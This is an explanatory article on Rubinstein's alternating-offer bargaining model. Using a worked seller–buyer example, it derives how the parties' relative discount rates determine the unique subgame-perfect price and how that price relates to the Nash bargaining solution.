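# Rubinstein's Alternating-Offer Bargaining Model: How Relative Patience Sets the Price of a Trade

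## What problem does the model solve, and what are its rules?

Rubinstein's alternating-offer bargaining model is a mathematical account of how two parties divide a gain that neither can obtain without the other. The parties take turns proposing a division, and both lose something by delay. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the model in the 1982 paper *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists have since used it in theories of markets where buyers and sellers meet in pairs and negotiate.

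Suppose a seller and a buyer are bargaining over the price of a single good. Selling it costs the seller 40, which may be the expense of making the good or the value of keeping it, and the seller bears this cost only if the sale happens. The good is worth 100 to the buyer. The seller's cost (c) is therefore the lowest price the seller would accept, and the buyer's value (v) is the highest price the buyer would pay.

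A sale at price p gives the seller a gain of p − 40 and the buyer a gain of 100 − p. At a price of 41, the seller gains 1 and the buyer 59; at 70, each gains 30. Neither gains anything without a sale, so any price strictly between 40 and 100 is better for both than no trade. At exactly 40 or 100, one party gets the whole gain and the other comes out even. The two gains add up to 60 at any price, so the price affects only how the parties divide this total. Economists call the total, v − c, the surplus.

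### Why the price looked indeterminate

Francis Edgeworth argued in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that when two traders deal only with each other, their self-interest does not determine the terms. Self-interest gives both a reason to trade and rules out a price of 30 or 110, since one side would walk away. But raising the price from 60 to 61 only moves one unit from the buyer to the seller, and nothing in the problem as described favours either price. A rival seller with a cost of 45 would narrow the range by stopping the first seller from getting more than 45, but here there is only one seller and one buyer.

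For decades economists filled the gap with "bargaining ability", a notion that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) call vague in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory as a field with their 1944 book, thought the outcome would depend on psychological traits outside their theory. Explaining the price by ability is largely circular, because ability is mostly observed through the result. If the price is 85, we infer that the seller was the better bargainer, and then use that inference to explain the price.

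The mathematician John Nash gave a definite answer in 1950. He assumed two highly rational people of equal bargaining skill and listed conditions that a reasonable solution should satisfy: no other agreement is better for both; parties in interchangeable positions gain equally; the units used to measure each party's satisfaction make no difference; and removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. If both parties value money in proportion to its amount, the rule gives a price of 70 in the example, where the product is 30 × 30 = 900; at 60 it is 20 × 40 = 800. Nobody makes an offer or waits for an answer in Nash's solution, so it does not account for what the parties lose by waiting.

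Rubinstein modeled the negotiation itself and derived the price from what each party would rationally offer and accept. The focus on time goes back to the economist John Cross, who observed in 1969 that parties who did not care when they agreed would have no reason to care whether they agreed at all. The aim is to predict a price, and Binmore and colleagues expressly set aside the questions of what price would be just and what price a reasonable arbiter would impose.

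### What Ståhl had done with a deadline

Ingolf Ståhl, of the Stockholm School of Economics, studied alternating offers before Rubinstein did. In *Bargaining Theory* (1972), he analyzed them with a deadline that both parties knew. In *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1992), a later paper on games of this type, two parties must finish bargaining within a week and in a fixed number of rounds.

A deadline makes it possible to reason backwards from the last round, which game theorists call backward induction. Suppose the seller makes the last offer. The buyer must choose between the seller's price and nothing, so the seller can ask for 100, or slightly less. In the round before that, the buyer must offer a price high enough that the seller would not rather wait. That price determines the offer in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

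Backward induction needs a last round to start from. When Ståhl let the talks run without limit, he assumed preferences under which a critical period would arrive, when one party would rather yield than continue, regardless of what might come later. Backward induction could then start from that period instead of a deadline. Many negotiations have neither a deadline nor a critical period, and a deadline can also have too much influence on the outcome. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that if the parties are indifferent to delay within the deadline, whoever makes the final offer gets the entire surplus. Rubinstein removed the deadline and kept the preferences the same from round to round, so he needed a different method of proof.

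### The rules

- In each round one party names a price, which may be any number, and the other accepts or refuses. The time between one offer and the next is Δ.
- If the other party accepts, the sale takes place at once and the game ends. If not, the party who refused makes the next offer.
- No round is the last. The parties may in principle refuse each other's offers for ever, and then both gain nothing.
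- Earlier words bind nobody. A buyer who offered 60 may offer 55 next time, and a seller who described 90 as final may go on to accept 85.
- Each party knows the seller's cost, the buyer's value, how much delay costs the other side, and every offer so far.

Binmore and colleagues compare the procedure to haggling in a bazaar, but they concede that real bargaining rarely follows the exact procedures such theories describe. The last rule is the hardest to satisfy, because real buyers seldom know a seller's cost, let alone how impatient the seller is.

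The model also needs its rule against binding commitments to predict a price. Suppose the seller could commit to taking no less than 85. The buyer's best reply would be to pay 85. But the same holds for 50 or 95, so the price would depend on who managed to commit to what, and the theory would leave it undetermined, as Edgeworth did. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Binmore and colleagues doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments. Anyone can call an offer final, but the other side has reason to believe it only if the speaker would still want to walk away after a refusal.

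As for what the parties want, they care about the price and the date of the sale and about nothing else. They feel no embarrassment, for instance, at accepting a worse offer than one they turned down earlier. Rubinstein's 1982 paper imposes a few further conditions on their preferences:

- At any given date, each party prefers a price that gives it more.
- Each prefers a given gain sooner rather than later, and prefers a late gain to none.
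- The choice between a smaller gain now and a larger one next round comes out the same whether "now" is the first round or the fiftieth.
- Small changes in a price do not produce jumps in preference.
- The larger the gain, the more compensation a party needs for waiting.

### Discount rates and discount factors

In the simplest preferences of this kind, which the running example uses, a delayed gain loses a constant proportion of its value per unit of time. A party's discount rate (r) measures how fast that value falls. The seller's rate is 5% a year and the buyer's is 10%, so the seller is more patient. A party's rate may reflect what it could earn on its money elsewhere, or how much it wants to finish bargaining.

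The discount factor (δ) is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps when the parties delay it by one round. The two measures are linked by

δ = e^(−rΔ), or, in the other direction, r = −ln(δ) / Δ,

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and Δ is in years if r is a yearly rate. For the two parties in the example the conversion gives these factors:

| Length of a round | Seller (r = 5% a year) | Buyer (r = 10% a year) |
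|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.9512 | 0.9048 |
| One month | 0.9958 | 0.9917 |
| One day | 0.99986 | 0.99973 |

At a price of 70 each party gains 30. If they put the same sale off for a year, the seller values that gain today at 30 × 0.9512, or about 28.54, and the buyer at 30 × 0.9048, or about 27.15. The year costs the seller 1.46 and the buyer 2.85. (A rate of 10% takes slightly less than 10% off over a year because it applies continuously, to an amount that is already shrinking.)

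A discount factor depends on the length of the round as well as on the person's patience. A buyer with a discount rate of 10% a year has a factor of 0.9048 when offers come once a year and 0.99973 when they come once a day. The rate is the same in both cases, so it is better for comparing how patient people are.

### Why Nash equilibrium does not settle the price

The model describes rational behavior in terms of strategies. In game theory, a strategy specifies what a party would do after every possible course of the talks, including courses that the strategy itself would prevent. For example, if a seller plans to ask for 70 and expects the buyer to accept, the seller's strategy must still include a response to a refusal. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading these unused parts of a strategy as the other side's beliefs, because the buyer, in deciding whether to refuse, has to think about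 what the seller would do next.

Nash also supplied the standard test for a pair of strategies. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither party could do better by switching strategies while the other's stays fixed. For any price p from 40 to 100, suppose the seller always asks for p and accepts p or more, while the buyer always offers p and accepts p or less. They agree on p in the first round. Neither can gain by switching, because this buyer never pays more than p and this seller never accepts less. Every price in the range is therefore a Nash equilibrium outcome, so the price is again indeterminate.

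When p is 41, the buyer's strategy is in effect a threat never to pay more than 41. If the buyer would really behave that way, the seller does best to take 41, for a gain of 1. In equilibrium the seller asks for exactly 41, so the buyer never has to carry out the threat. The Nash test looks at each strategy only from the start of the game, so it doesn't check whether the buyer would want to carry out the threat.

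Reinhard Selten, a German economist, proposed a stricter test called subgame-perfect equilibrium. A pair of strategies passes if neither party could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including points the talks would never reach if both followed their strategies. The part of the game that remains from any given point is called a subgame.

With one offer a month, the pair of strategies fails the test because the buyer would not carry out the threat. If the seller asks for 41.40, the buyer gains 58.60 by accepting. If the buyer refuses, as threatened, the best outcome the two strategies allow is a purchase at 41 next month. That gain of 59 is worth 59 × 0.9917, or 58.51, today, so accepting is better. The buyer would accept any price below about 41.49, and a seller who sees this will ask for more than 41.

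The seller can also bluff by saying "I will never take less than 99", but this threat fails for the same reason as the buyer's. Refusing an offer and waiting a month for 99 costs this seller about 0.25, so the seller would accept anything above 98.75. Each threat claims 59 of the 60 units of surplus, but the buyer would concede twice as much as the seller because a month's delay costs the buyer twice as much.

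One essential feature of the set-up is that the parties lose by waiting. Without that impatience, subgame perfection would not rule out any price in these talks. If the buyer lost nothing by refusing 41.40 and buying at 41 a month later, the threat to do so would be credible. Osborne and Rubinstein prove, for a version in which only one party makes offers, that without discounting every division of the surplus is a subgame-perfect outcome, and that the parties may never agree.

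The model also assumes that prices can vary finely. If the parties could name only whole numbers, a seller who wanted more than 41 would have to ask for at least 42. The buyer would refuse, because accepting 42 leaves 58, less than the 58.51 from waiting a month. Binmore and colleagues show that when the smallest step in price is large relative to the cost of one round's delay, any division can again be an equilibrium. They consider this a real limit on the theory, but think bargainers usually distinguish prices more finely than degrees of impatience.

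Rejecting one threat does not determine the price. If the buyer would pay 41.40, the seller would refuse an offer of 41, because a gain of 1.40 next month is worth more to the seller than a gain of 1 today. The buyer then can't count on buying at 41 after a refusal, and would accept a price even higher than 41.40. Each correction changes what the parties can expect from waiting, which forces another correction. Rubinstein proved that exactly one pair of strategies needs no correction at any point. In this model, a party's "bargaining power" is the share of the surplus it receives under that pair.

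## Which price do the two parties agree on, and why only that one?

In the running example, with one offer a year, the price is 80.99 if the seller makes the first offer and 78.99 if the buyer does. In both cases the first offer gives the other party exactly what it could get by refusing and waiting, and the other party accepts. The example uses year-long rounds to make the effect of delay easy to see in the arithmetic, though real bargainers rarely wait that long between offers.

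### The two offers

Suppose for now that the seller always asks for a price p_S, the buyer always offers a price p_B, and each accepts the other's price.

A buyer who hears the seller's price can accept it and gain v − p_S. Or the buyer can refuse, buy at p_B a round later, and gain v − p_B then, which is worth δ_B(v − p_B) today. The buyer therefore accepts any price that leaves more than this amount and refuses any price that leaves less. The seller wants the highest price the buyer will accept, so p_S must leave the buyer indifferent:

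v − p_S = δ_B(v − p_B).

When the buyer makes the offer, the seller can accept a gain of p_B − c, or refuse and sell at p_S a round later. The buyer wants the lowest price the seller will accept, so

p_B − c = δ_S(p_S − c).

Each price depends on the other, but two equations in two unknowns determine both. The solution takes three steps.

1. The buyer's gain at p_B is the surplus less the seller's gain. By the second equation, v − p_B = (v − c) − δ_S(p_S − c).
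2. Putting this into the first equation gives v − p_S = δ_B(v − c) − δ_Sδ_B(p_S − c).
3. The left side equals (v − c) − (p_S − c). Collecting the terms in p_S − c gives (p_S − c)(1 − δ_Sδ_B) = (v − c)(1 − δ_B).

The two prices are therefore

p_S = c + (v − c)(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_Sδ_B),

p_B = c + δ_S(p_S − c).

With one-year rounds, 1 − δ_B is 0.09516 and 1 − δ_Sδ_B is 0.13929. The seller's price is 40 + 60 × 0.09516/0.13929, or about 80.99, and the buyer's is 40 + 0.9512 × 40.99, or about 78.99. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) writes the seller's price equivalently as a weighted average of the buyer's value and the seller's cost. In this example, the weights are 68.3% on the value of 100 and 31.7% on the cost of 40.

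The difference of 2.00 between the two prices is the first proposer's advantage, which exists because a party must wait a round before making a counteroffer. A buyer who makes the opening offer gains 21.01. If the seller opens instead, the buyer can refuse and still gain 21.01, but only a year later, which is worth 19.01 today. The seller can therefore offer the buyer a gain of 19.01 and keep the rest.

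Making the first offer helps even a party that is no more patient than the other. If both parties discounted at 5% a year, the price would be 70.75 when the seller opened and 69.25 when the buyer did. The advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter. With monthly offers and the original discount rates, the two prices are 80.08 and 79.92, and both approach 80 as offers come faster still.

### Why neither party gains by deviating

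The seller always asks for 80.99 and accepts 78.99 or more. The buyer always offers 78.99 and accepts 80.99 or less. To pass Selten's test, these strategies must remain best responses to each other even after an offer that neither party would make under them. The table shows what happens when a party departs from its strategy once and then returns to it. Gains are in today's value.

| Situation | Deviation | Gain from deviating | Gain from following the strategy |
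|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the offer | Asks for 85; the buyer refuses, and they trade at 78.99 a year later | 37.09 | 40.99 |
| Seller makes the offer | Asks for 80; the buyer accepts | 40.00 | 40.99 |
| Seller hears an offer of 75 | Accepts | 35.00 | 38.99 |
| Seller hears an offer of 79.50 | Refuses, and sells at 80.99 a year later | 38.99 | 39.50 |
| Buyer makes the offer | Offers 75; the seller refuses, and they trade at 80.99 a year later | 17.20 | 21.01 |
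| Buyer makes the offer | Offers 80; the seller accepts | 20.00 | 21.01 |
| Buyer hears a price of 85 | Accepts | 15.00 | 19.01 |
| Buyer hears a price of 80.50 | Refuses, and buys at 78.99 a year later | 19.01 | 19.50 |

The same reasoning applies to deviations of any size, because the buyer always refuses an asking price above 80.99 and the seller always earns less by asking for a lower one.

Battigalli (2023), in *Bargaining with Alternating Offers*, finds the solution by working up from a two-round game, then confirms it by checking that neither party can gain by changing a single move. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that this check is enough for games that must end, but it can fail in games without an end. For example, imagine a game in which a person receives nothing if they stop on any day but wins a prize if they never stop. A plan to stop every day passes the check because continuing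 for one day and stopping the next also yields nothing, even though never stopping would be better.

Discounting rules out such cases here, because gains in the distant future are worth almost nothing today. We can also see directly that a longer series of deviations would not help the seller. This buyer never pays more than 80.99 in any round, so the seller can gain at most 40.99, and less after any delay. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

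### Why no other price survives

So far the argument has assumed that each party repeats the same offer whatever has happened before. Strategies that depend on what has happened before can support strange outcomes. In one equilibrium of Osborne and Rubinstein's game with one-sided offers and no discounting, the party making the offers always asks for the whole surplus and the other always refuses, so they never agree. The first party never softens its offer because the other would take that as a sign of weakness and expect to get everything from then on.

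Some economists avoid such cases by considering only strategies that ignore the past. Binmore and colleagues reject this restriction because a strategy also describes what the other side expects. With the restriction, the buyer in the example would still expect the seller to ask for 80.99 in the next round, even after hearing 90 in every round so far. Binmore and colleagues want a proof that covers every possible strategy, and discounting makes one possible.

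The proof narrows the range of prices that any subgame-perfect equilibrium could produce. We start with the talks that the seller opens and assume only that the buyer will not pay more than 100.

- The seller's gain can't exceed 60. If the buyer makes an offer, the seller can therefore expect at most 60 a year after refusing, which is worth 57.07 today. The seller must accept any offer above 97.07, so a buyer who makes an offer can be sure of a gain of about 2.93.
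- A buyer who hears the seller's opening price can refuse it and count on that 2.93 a year later. This is worth 2.65 today, so the buyer will not pay more than 97.35.
- The seller's gain is now at most 57.35 instead of 60. Repeating the argument from there lowers the highest possible price to 95.07, and so on.

The lowest possible price rises in the same way. The seller will not sell below 40, so a buyer who refuses the seller's opening price and makes an offer a year later gains at most 60, worth 54.29 today. The buyer must therefore accept any opening price below 45.71, and the seller can be sure of getting almost that much. Repeating the argument raises this lower limit to 50.62. With further repetition, the upper and lower limits both approach 80.99.

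This argument starts from the claim that the buyer won't pay more than 100. The claim holds under discounting, because a buyer with nothing to gain from a trade can refuse forever without losing anything. Schweighofer-Kodritsch shows that it can fail if a party dislikes the haggling itself and would pay to end it.

A method from Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, replaces the endless repetition with a few lines of algebra. They studied a firm that bargains with its workers and can, with some difficulty, switch to outside workers. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, gives a short version of the proof for two parties with different discount factors.

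Let M_S and m_S be the highest and lowest gains that the seller can receive in any subgame-perfect equilibrium of talks that the seller opens. (Strictly, these are the tightest bounds on the gain, since a highest or lowest gain might not exist.) Let M_B and m_B be the same bounds for the buyer in talks that the buyer opens. After a refusal, the rest of the talks is the same game as one that the refusing party opens, only a round later, so the same four numbers apply at every stage.

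1. A buyer who refuses the seller's offer can hope for at most M_B a round later, worth δ_B M_B now. The buyer accepts any price that leaves more than this, so the seller can secure almost all the rest: m_S ≥ (v − c) − δ_B M_B.
2. A seller who refuses the buyer's offer can count on at least m_S a round later, worth δ_S m_S now. The seller accepts nothing less, so M_B ≤ (v − c) − δ_S m_S. The buyer can't get round this limit by making an offer that the seller will refuse, because the seller would still get at least m_S next round and the buyer would get what remained a round late.
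3. Putting the second inequality into the first gives m_S ≥ (v − c)(1 − δ_B) + δ_Sδ_B m_S. Hence m_S ≥ (v − c)(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Sδ_B), which in the example is 40.99.
4. Exchanging "highest" and "lowest" throughout gives M_S ≤ (v − c) − δ_B m_B and m_B ≥ (v − c) − δ_S M_S. Together they give M_S ≤ (v − c)(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Sδ_B), which is again 40.99.

When the seller makes the first offer, the seller's lowest gain is at least 40.99 and the highest is at most 40.99, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the seller exactly 40.99. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that a buyer who makes the first offer always gains exactly 21.01. This is Rubinstein's 1982 theorem for two parties who discount future gains. Ray notes that uniqueness fails with three or more parties.

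### Why they agree at once

The proof also shows that the parties trade immediately. When the seller opens the talks, the buyer can always refuse and collect 21.01 a year later, so the buyer's gain must be worth at least 19.01 today. The seller's gain is 40.99. Together these make 60, the whole surplus, which the parties can get only by trading today, because a sale a year later would be worth less to both of them. So in every equilibrium the seller asks for 80.99 in the first round and the buyer accepts.

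In equilibrium the buyer accepts an offer of exactly 80.99, even though the buyer is indifferent between accepting and refusing it. If the buyer refused 80.99 but accepted anything lower, the seller would want to ask for slightly less than 80.99. But whatever price the seller chose, the buyer would also accept a slightly higher one. The seller would therefore have no best offer, so the pair of strategies could not be an equilibrium.

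The parties trade immediately, but the price depends on what each would lose by waiting. If the buyer refused the seller's offer, they would trade at 78.99 a year later, when the seller's gain would be worth 37.09 in today's terms and the buyer's 19.01. The delay would reduce the total surplus by 3.90, and the seller would bear the whole loss, since the buyer would get 19.01 either way. The seller therefore does better by making an offer that the buyer will accept. Because the seller knows the buyer's value and discount rate, the seller can calculate exactly how much gain that offer must leave the buyer.

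The model therefore can't explain a long strike or weeks of haggling without a further assumption, such as uncertainty about how patient the other side is. Subgame perfection alone doesn't guarantee prompt agreement either. Binmore and colleagues point out that when a game has several equilibria, some may involve refused offers and wasted time, even though both parties know everything about each other. In Rubinstein's model with discounting, agreement is immediate because the equilibrium is unique.

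### The same price from games with a deadline

Ståhl's method of reasoning backwards from a deadline gives the same price if the deadline is far enough away. Suppose again that the seller makes the first offer and each round lasts a year.

With one round, the seller's first offer is also the last, so the price is 100. With two rounds, the buyer makes the last offer and could buy at 40, for a gain of 60. Because that gain is a year away, it is worth 54.29 to the buyer today, so the seller can ask for only 45.71. With three rounds, the seller again makes the last offer and could sell at 100. In the second round, the buyer would have to offer 97.07 to make the seller as well off as selling at 100 a year later, which would leave the buyer 2.93. That 2.93 is worth 2.65 in the first round, so the seller's opening price is 97.35.

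| Number of rounds | Opening price if the seller makes the last offer | Opening price if the buyer makes the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | |
| 2 | | 45.71 |
| 3 | 97.35 | |
| 4 | | 50.62 |
| 5 | 95.07 | |
| 10 | | 61.63 |
| 11 | 89.97 | |
| 20 | | 71.84 |
| 21 | 85.23 | |
| 50 | | 80.03 |
| 51 | 81.44 | |
| 100 | | 80.97 |
| 101 | 81.00 | |

These numbers also appeared as limits on the price in the uniqueness argument. That argument began by supposing that the seller might get the whole surplus at some later stage, as a seller who makes the last offer before a deadline would. Adding two rounds multiplies the price's distance from 80.99 by δ_Sδ_B, or about 0.86, so the swings gradually shrink toward zero. If neither party discounted, δ_Sδ_B would be 1 and the swings would never shrink.

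Binmore and colleagues report a more general result, which Binmore obtained geometrically in 1985. If the game without a deadline has a unique equilibrium outcome, the outcomes of games with deadlines approach it as the deadline moves later. His method requires only that the available gains shrink over time, so it also covers parties whose impatience changes during the talks.

The effect of a deadline depends on how much time is left before it, so fitting in more rounds by making offers faster does not weaken it, though the table may suggest that a few dozen rounds are enough to make it harmless. Suppose the parties exchange offers every day, and the chance to trade disappears after about a year. If the seller makes the first offer and also the last, on day 365, the opening price is about 98.56. If the talks run one day longer and the buyer makes the last offer, the opening price is about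 42.90. At discount rates of 5% and 10%, a party loses little value by waiting a year, compared with the advantage of making a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller who was sure of making that offer could wait and gain 60 a year later, worth 57.07 today, and so would refuse anything much worse in the meantime.

The model therefore predicts a price near 80 for parties who face no firm deadline for many years, or who are so impatient that a deadline a few months away hardly matters to them. A deadline that the parties expect to extend does not have the same effect as a firm one, because the party making the "last" offer can't credibly refuse to keep negotiating.

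### What the theorem assumes about preferences

Rubinstein's 1982 paper covers more than discounting at a constant rate. Rasmusen (2001) explains that the original proof is difficult because it holds for any preferences that satisfy Rubinstein's conditions, whereas most later work uses special cases with simpler proofs. Each condition supports a particular step of the proof.

- The preference for a better price is why the party making an offer asks for as much as the other will accept, and why the other accepts anything better than waiting.
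- Impatience makes refusal costly, and it is why a delayed sale can't be worth as much to the two parties together as an immediate one.
- Because preferences about waiting one round don't change as the talks go on, every round in which the seller makes an offer is the start of the same game, and a single p_S and a single p_B are enough. Otherwise the seller's price in round one might differ from the seller's price in round three, and two equations could not determine them all.
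- The absence of jumps in preference works together with a further condition, that for any gain next round there is some gain today that the party likes equally well. They ensure that some price leaves the other party exactly indifferent, so the two equations have at least one solution.
- The condition that a larger gain needs more compensation for delay ensures that the equations have only one solution.

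Constant discounting satisfies the last condition. A seller who is about to gain 10 needs an extra 0.51 to wait a year, while a seller who is about to gain 40 needs an extra 2.05.

This leads to a single solution because the gap between p_S and p_B must exactly compensate each party for waiting one round. The seller is indifferent between selling at p_B now and at p_S next round, and the buyer is indifferent between paying p_S now and p_B next round. In the example, each party needs 2.00 as compensation.

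Suppose there were a second solution in which the buyer offered 88.99 instead of 78.99. The seller would have more to gain and would need 2.51 more to wait a year, so the seller's price would be 91.50. But at 91.50 the buyer would have only 8.50 to gain, and would be willing to wait a year for a price 0.89 lower. The gap between the two prices can't be both 2.51 and 0.89. Any higher pair of prices fails in the same way, because the seller would need more compensation for waiting and the buyer less. Any lower pair fails for the opposite reason.

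The argument fails if the compensation does not grow with the gain, for example, when each round costs a party a fixed sum. If that sum is the same for both parties, a range of prices satisfies the two equations.

Binmore and colleagues show that there is only one solution if each extra unit of money adds no more to a party's satisfaction than the one before. If satisfaction is not proportional to money, the exact price formula no longer applies, but the two indifference conditions still do. Suppose the buyer's satisfaction grows with the square root of the gain, so that a gain four times as large is only twice as satisfying. If the buyer discounts that satisfaction at 10% a year and nothing else changes, the seller's opening price rises from 80.99 to 89.17. This buyer would give up more money to avoid a year's delay, and bargains exactly as if satisfaction were proportional to money and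 the discount rate were 20%.

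## How does the ratio of discount rates become bargaining power?

As rounds get shorter, both parties' offers approach a price of 80. At that price, the seller gets two-thirds of the surplus because the buyer's discount rate is two-thirds of the sum of the two rates.

Binmore and colleagues give two reasons to study the model with very short rounds. First, a bargainer who has just refused a price would like to make a counteroffer at once, and has to wait a month or a year only because of the model's rules. Second, the first proposer's advantage disappears when rounds are very short.

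### From two prices to one

When the seller opens the talks, the seller's share of the surplus is (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Sδ_B). Writing the discount factors in terms of the rates turns this into

(1 − e^(−r_BΔ)) / (1 − e^(−(r_S + r_B)Δ)).

For a small number x, 1 − e^(−x) is almost equal to x; at x = 0.01, for instance, it is 0.00995. As Δ shrinks, the numerator therefore approaches r_BΔ and the denominator approaches (r_S + r_B)Δ. Both go to zero, but Δ cancels from the fraction, which leaves r_B/(r_S + r_B). The price is

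p = c + (v − c)·r_B/(r_S + r_B) = (r_S·c + r_B·v)/(r_S + r_B).

The buyer's offer approaches the same price as rounds get shorter, because it gives the seller δ_S times the gain from the seller's own offer, and δ_S approaches 1. With daily offers, the seller proposes 80.003 and the buyer proposes 79.997. The gap is roughly 2.00 times the length of a round in years, so it approaches zero as Δ does.

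In the example, the first version of the formula gives 40 + 60 × 10/15 = 80. The second gives (5 × 40 + 10 × 100)/15, which is also 80.

The rates cross over in this formula: the seller's share depends on the buyer's rate, and the buyer's share on the seller's. Dividing one gain by the other gives

(p − c)/(v − p) = r_B/r_S.

The buyer is twice as impatient as the seller, so the seller gains 40 and the buyer gains 20. The second version of the formula multiplies the buyer's value by the buyer's own rate because that value is the highest price the buyer would accept. The more impatient the buyer is, the closer the price comes to it.

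### Equal losses from waiting

At a price of 80, a short delay costs both parties the same amount of money. The seller loses value at 5% a year on a gain of 40, and the buyer at 10% a year on a gain of 20, so each loses 2 a year:

r_S(p − c) = r_B(v − p).

Solving this equation for p gives the price formula again. The losses are equal because the same gap between p_S and p_B has to compensate each party for waiting a round.

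A price other than 80 would not last. Suppose that offers come monthly and both parties expect to trade at 70 if they fail to agree today. A month's delay would cost the buyer 0.25 and the seller 0.12. The seller can therefore get 70.25 on the seller's turn, while the buyer can get the price down only to 69.88 on the buyer's turn. Reasoning back through one seller's turn and one buyer's turn raises the price by about 0.12, so parties who expect 70 later should agree on more than 70 now. If they expected 90, the same reasoning would lower the price, because a month's delay would cost the seller 0.21 and the buyer only 0.08. At 80, a month's delay costs each of them 0.17, so the two effects cancel.

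All of this happens in the parties' reasoning before anyone speaks, so no one sees the price climb from 70 to 80.

### How much patience is worth

The table applies the formula to a range of rates, with the cost at 40 and the value at 100.

| Seller's rate : buyer's rate | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 94.55 | 54.55 | 5.45 | 90.9% |
| 1 : 4 | 88.00 | 48.00 | 12.00 | 80.0% |
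| 1 : 2 | 80.00 | 40.00 | 20.00 | 66.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 70.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 | 50.0% |
| 2 : 1 | 60.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 | 33.3% |
| 4 : 1 | 52.00 | 12.00 | 48.00 | 20.0% |
| 10 : 1 | 45.45 | 5.45 | 54.55 | 9.1% |

If the two discount rates start equal, a seller who halves their own rate raises the price by 10, and halving it again adds only 8. Each further halving adds less because a buyer with less to gain from the trade also loses less by refusing an offer. A buyer ten times as impatient as the seller still gains 5.45 from the trade. The seller could get the full price of 100 only if they did not discount at all and the buyer did.

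The price depends only on the ratio of the discount rates. It would still be 80 if the rates were 10% and 20%, or 0.05% and 0.1%. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (Kryskowski and Kryskowski, 2020) quotes the economist Abhinay Muthoo, who compares bargaining to boxing, where the relatively stronger fighter wins, however strong the two are in absolute terms.

The ratio of the discount rates determines the price exactly only in the limit of very short rounds. With year-long rounds, doubling both rates keeps their ratio the same but moves the two prices from 80.99 and 78.99 to 81.96 and 77.97. Two-year rounds at the original rates would give the same prices, because a rate enters the model only when multiplied by the length of a round. Lowering both rates in the same proportion therefore has the same effect on the price as shortening the rounds.

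Discount rates can have a surprisingly large effect on the price even when delay costs very little. With daily offers, refusing a price of 80 costs either party about 0.005 units. Yet if the buyer's rate were 5% instead of 10%, the price would fall from 80 to 70. A small difference in the cost of one round can have this effect because each offer depends on what the parties expect in the next round, which depends on what they expect in the round after that, and so on without end.

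As in the games with a deadline, any distance from the equilibrium price shrinks as the parties reason back from a later date. At discount rates of 5% and 10%, and with short rounds, it halves about every 9.2 years. If both parties were certain that they would trade at 90 in 9.2 years, failing an earlier deal, they would agree on 85 today. Doubling both rates would cut the 9.2 years to 4.6. The absolute level of the rates does not appear in the price formula, but it still determines how much the parties' beliefs about the distant future affect the price. For patient parties, the prediction of 80 relies on both of them reasoning consistently about offers decades away.

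Very short rounds also bring back the problem with whole-number prices. If offers come hourly, an hour's delay costs the buyer at most 0.0007. Even a minimum price step of 0.01 is larger than that, so any price from 40 to 100 can be an equilibrium.

### The link to Nash's solution

Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives a price of 70. In the asymmetric Nash solution, each gain is first raised to a power that serves as that party's weight. The limiting price in Rubinstein's model is the asymmetric Nash solution with weights of 1/r_S and 1/r_B. It maximises

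(p − c)^(1/r_S) × (v − p)^(1/r_B).

The weights in the example are 1/0.05 = 20 for the seller and 1/0.10 = 10 for the buyer. Only their ratio affects which price is best, so we can use 2 and 1 instead and maximise (p − 40)²(100 − p). This product is 27,000 at a price of 70, 30,625 at 75, 32,000 at 80 and 30,375 at 85.

The connection holds because the two equilibrium offers always have the same weighted product, whatever the length of a round.

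1. Moving from the seller's offer to the buyer's multiplies the seller's gain by e^(−r_SΔ). Raising that factor to the power 1/r_S gives e^(−Δ).
2. The same move multiplies the buyer's gain by e^(r_BΔ). Raising that factor to the power 1/r_B gives e^(Δ).
3. The two factors cancel, so the weighted product does not change.

With year-long rounds, the seller's offer gives a product of 40.99² × 19.01 and the buyer's gives 38.99² × 21.01. Before rounding, the two products are equal, at about 31,940. As the price increases, the product rises to a single peak and then falls, so two different prices with the same product must lie on opposite sides of the peak. As rounds get shorter, the two offers move together, and they can meet only at the peak. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the product to zero again gives r_S(p − c) = r_B(v − p), the condition that waiting costs both parties the same.

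Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) set out this link in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* as a guide for economists who want to use Nash's formula. They derived it both for parties who dislike delay and for parties who fear that the talks may break down, a risk that produces its own weights. In either case, the economist has to choose utilities and a disagreement point that fit the parties' reason for settling. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they never agree, which here is a gain of zero.

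The weights can be interpreted in terms of time. In *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001) describe the solution as an agreement that meets the following condition: if one party would rather wait some length of time for a better deal than take the agreement now, the other party would rather wait just as long for the agreement than take that deal now. Dagan, Volij and Winter state the condition for parties with a common discount rate, but it also works for the two rates in the example.

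Suppose the proposed price is 80 and the seller holds out for 85. The seller would wait up to 2.4 years to gain 45 instead of 40, but the buyer would wait up to 2.9 years to pay 80 instead of 85, so the seller's demand fails. If the buyer instead holds out for 75, that demand also fails, because the buyer would wait up to 2.2 years and the seller up to 2.7. A price of 70 would not survive the same test, because a seller holding out for 75 would wait up to 3.1 years and the buyer only 1.8.

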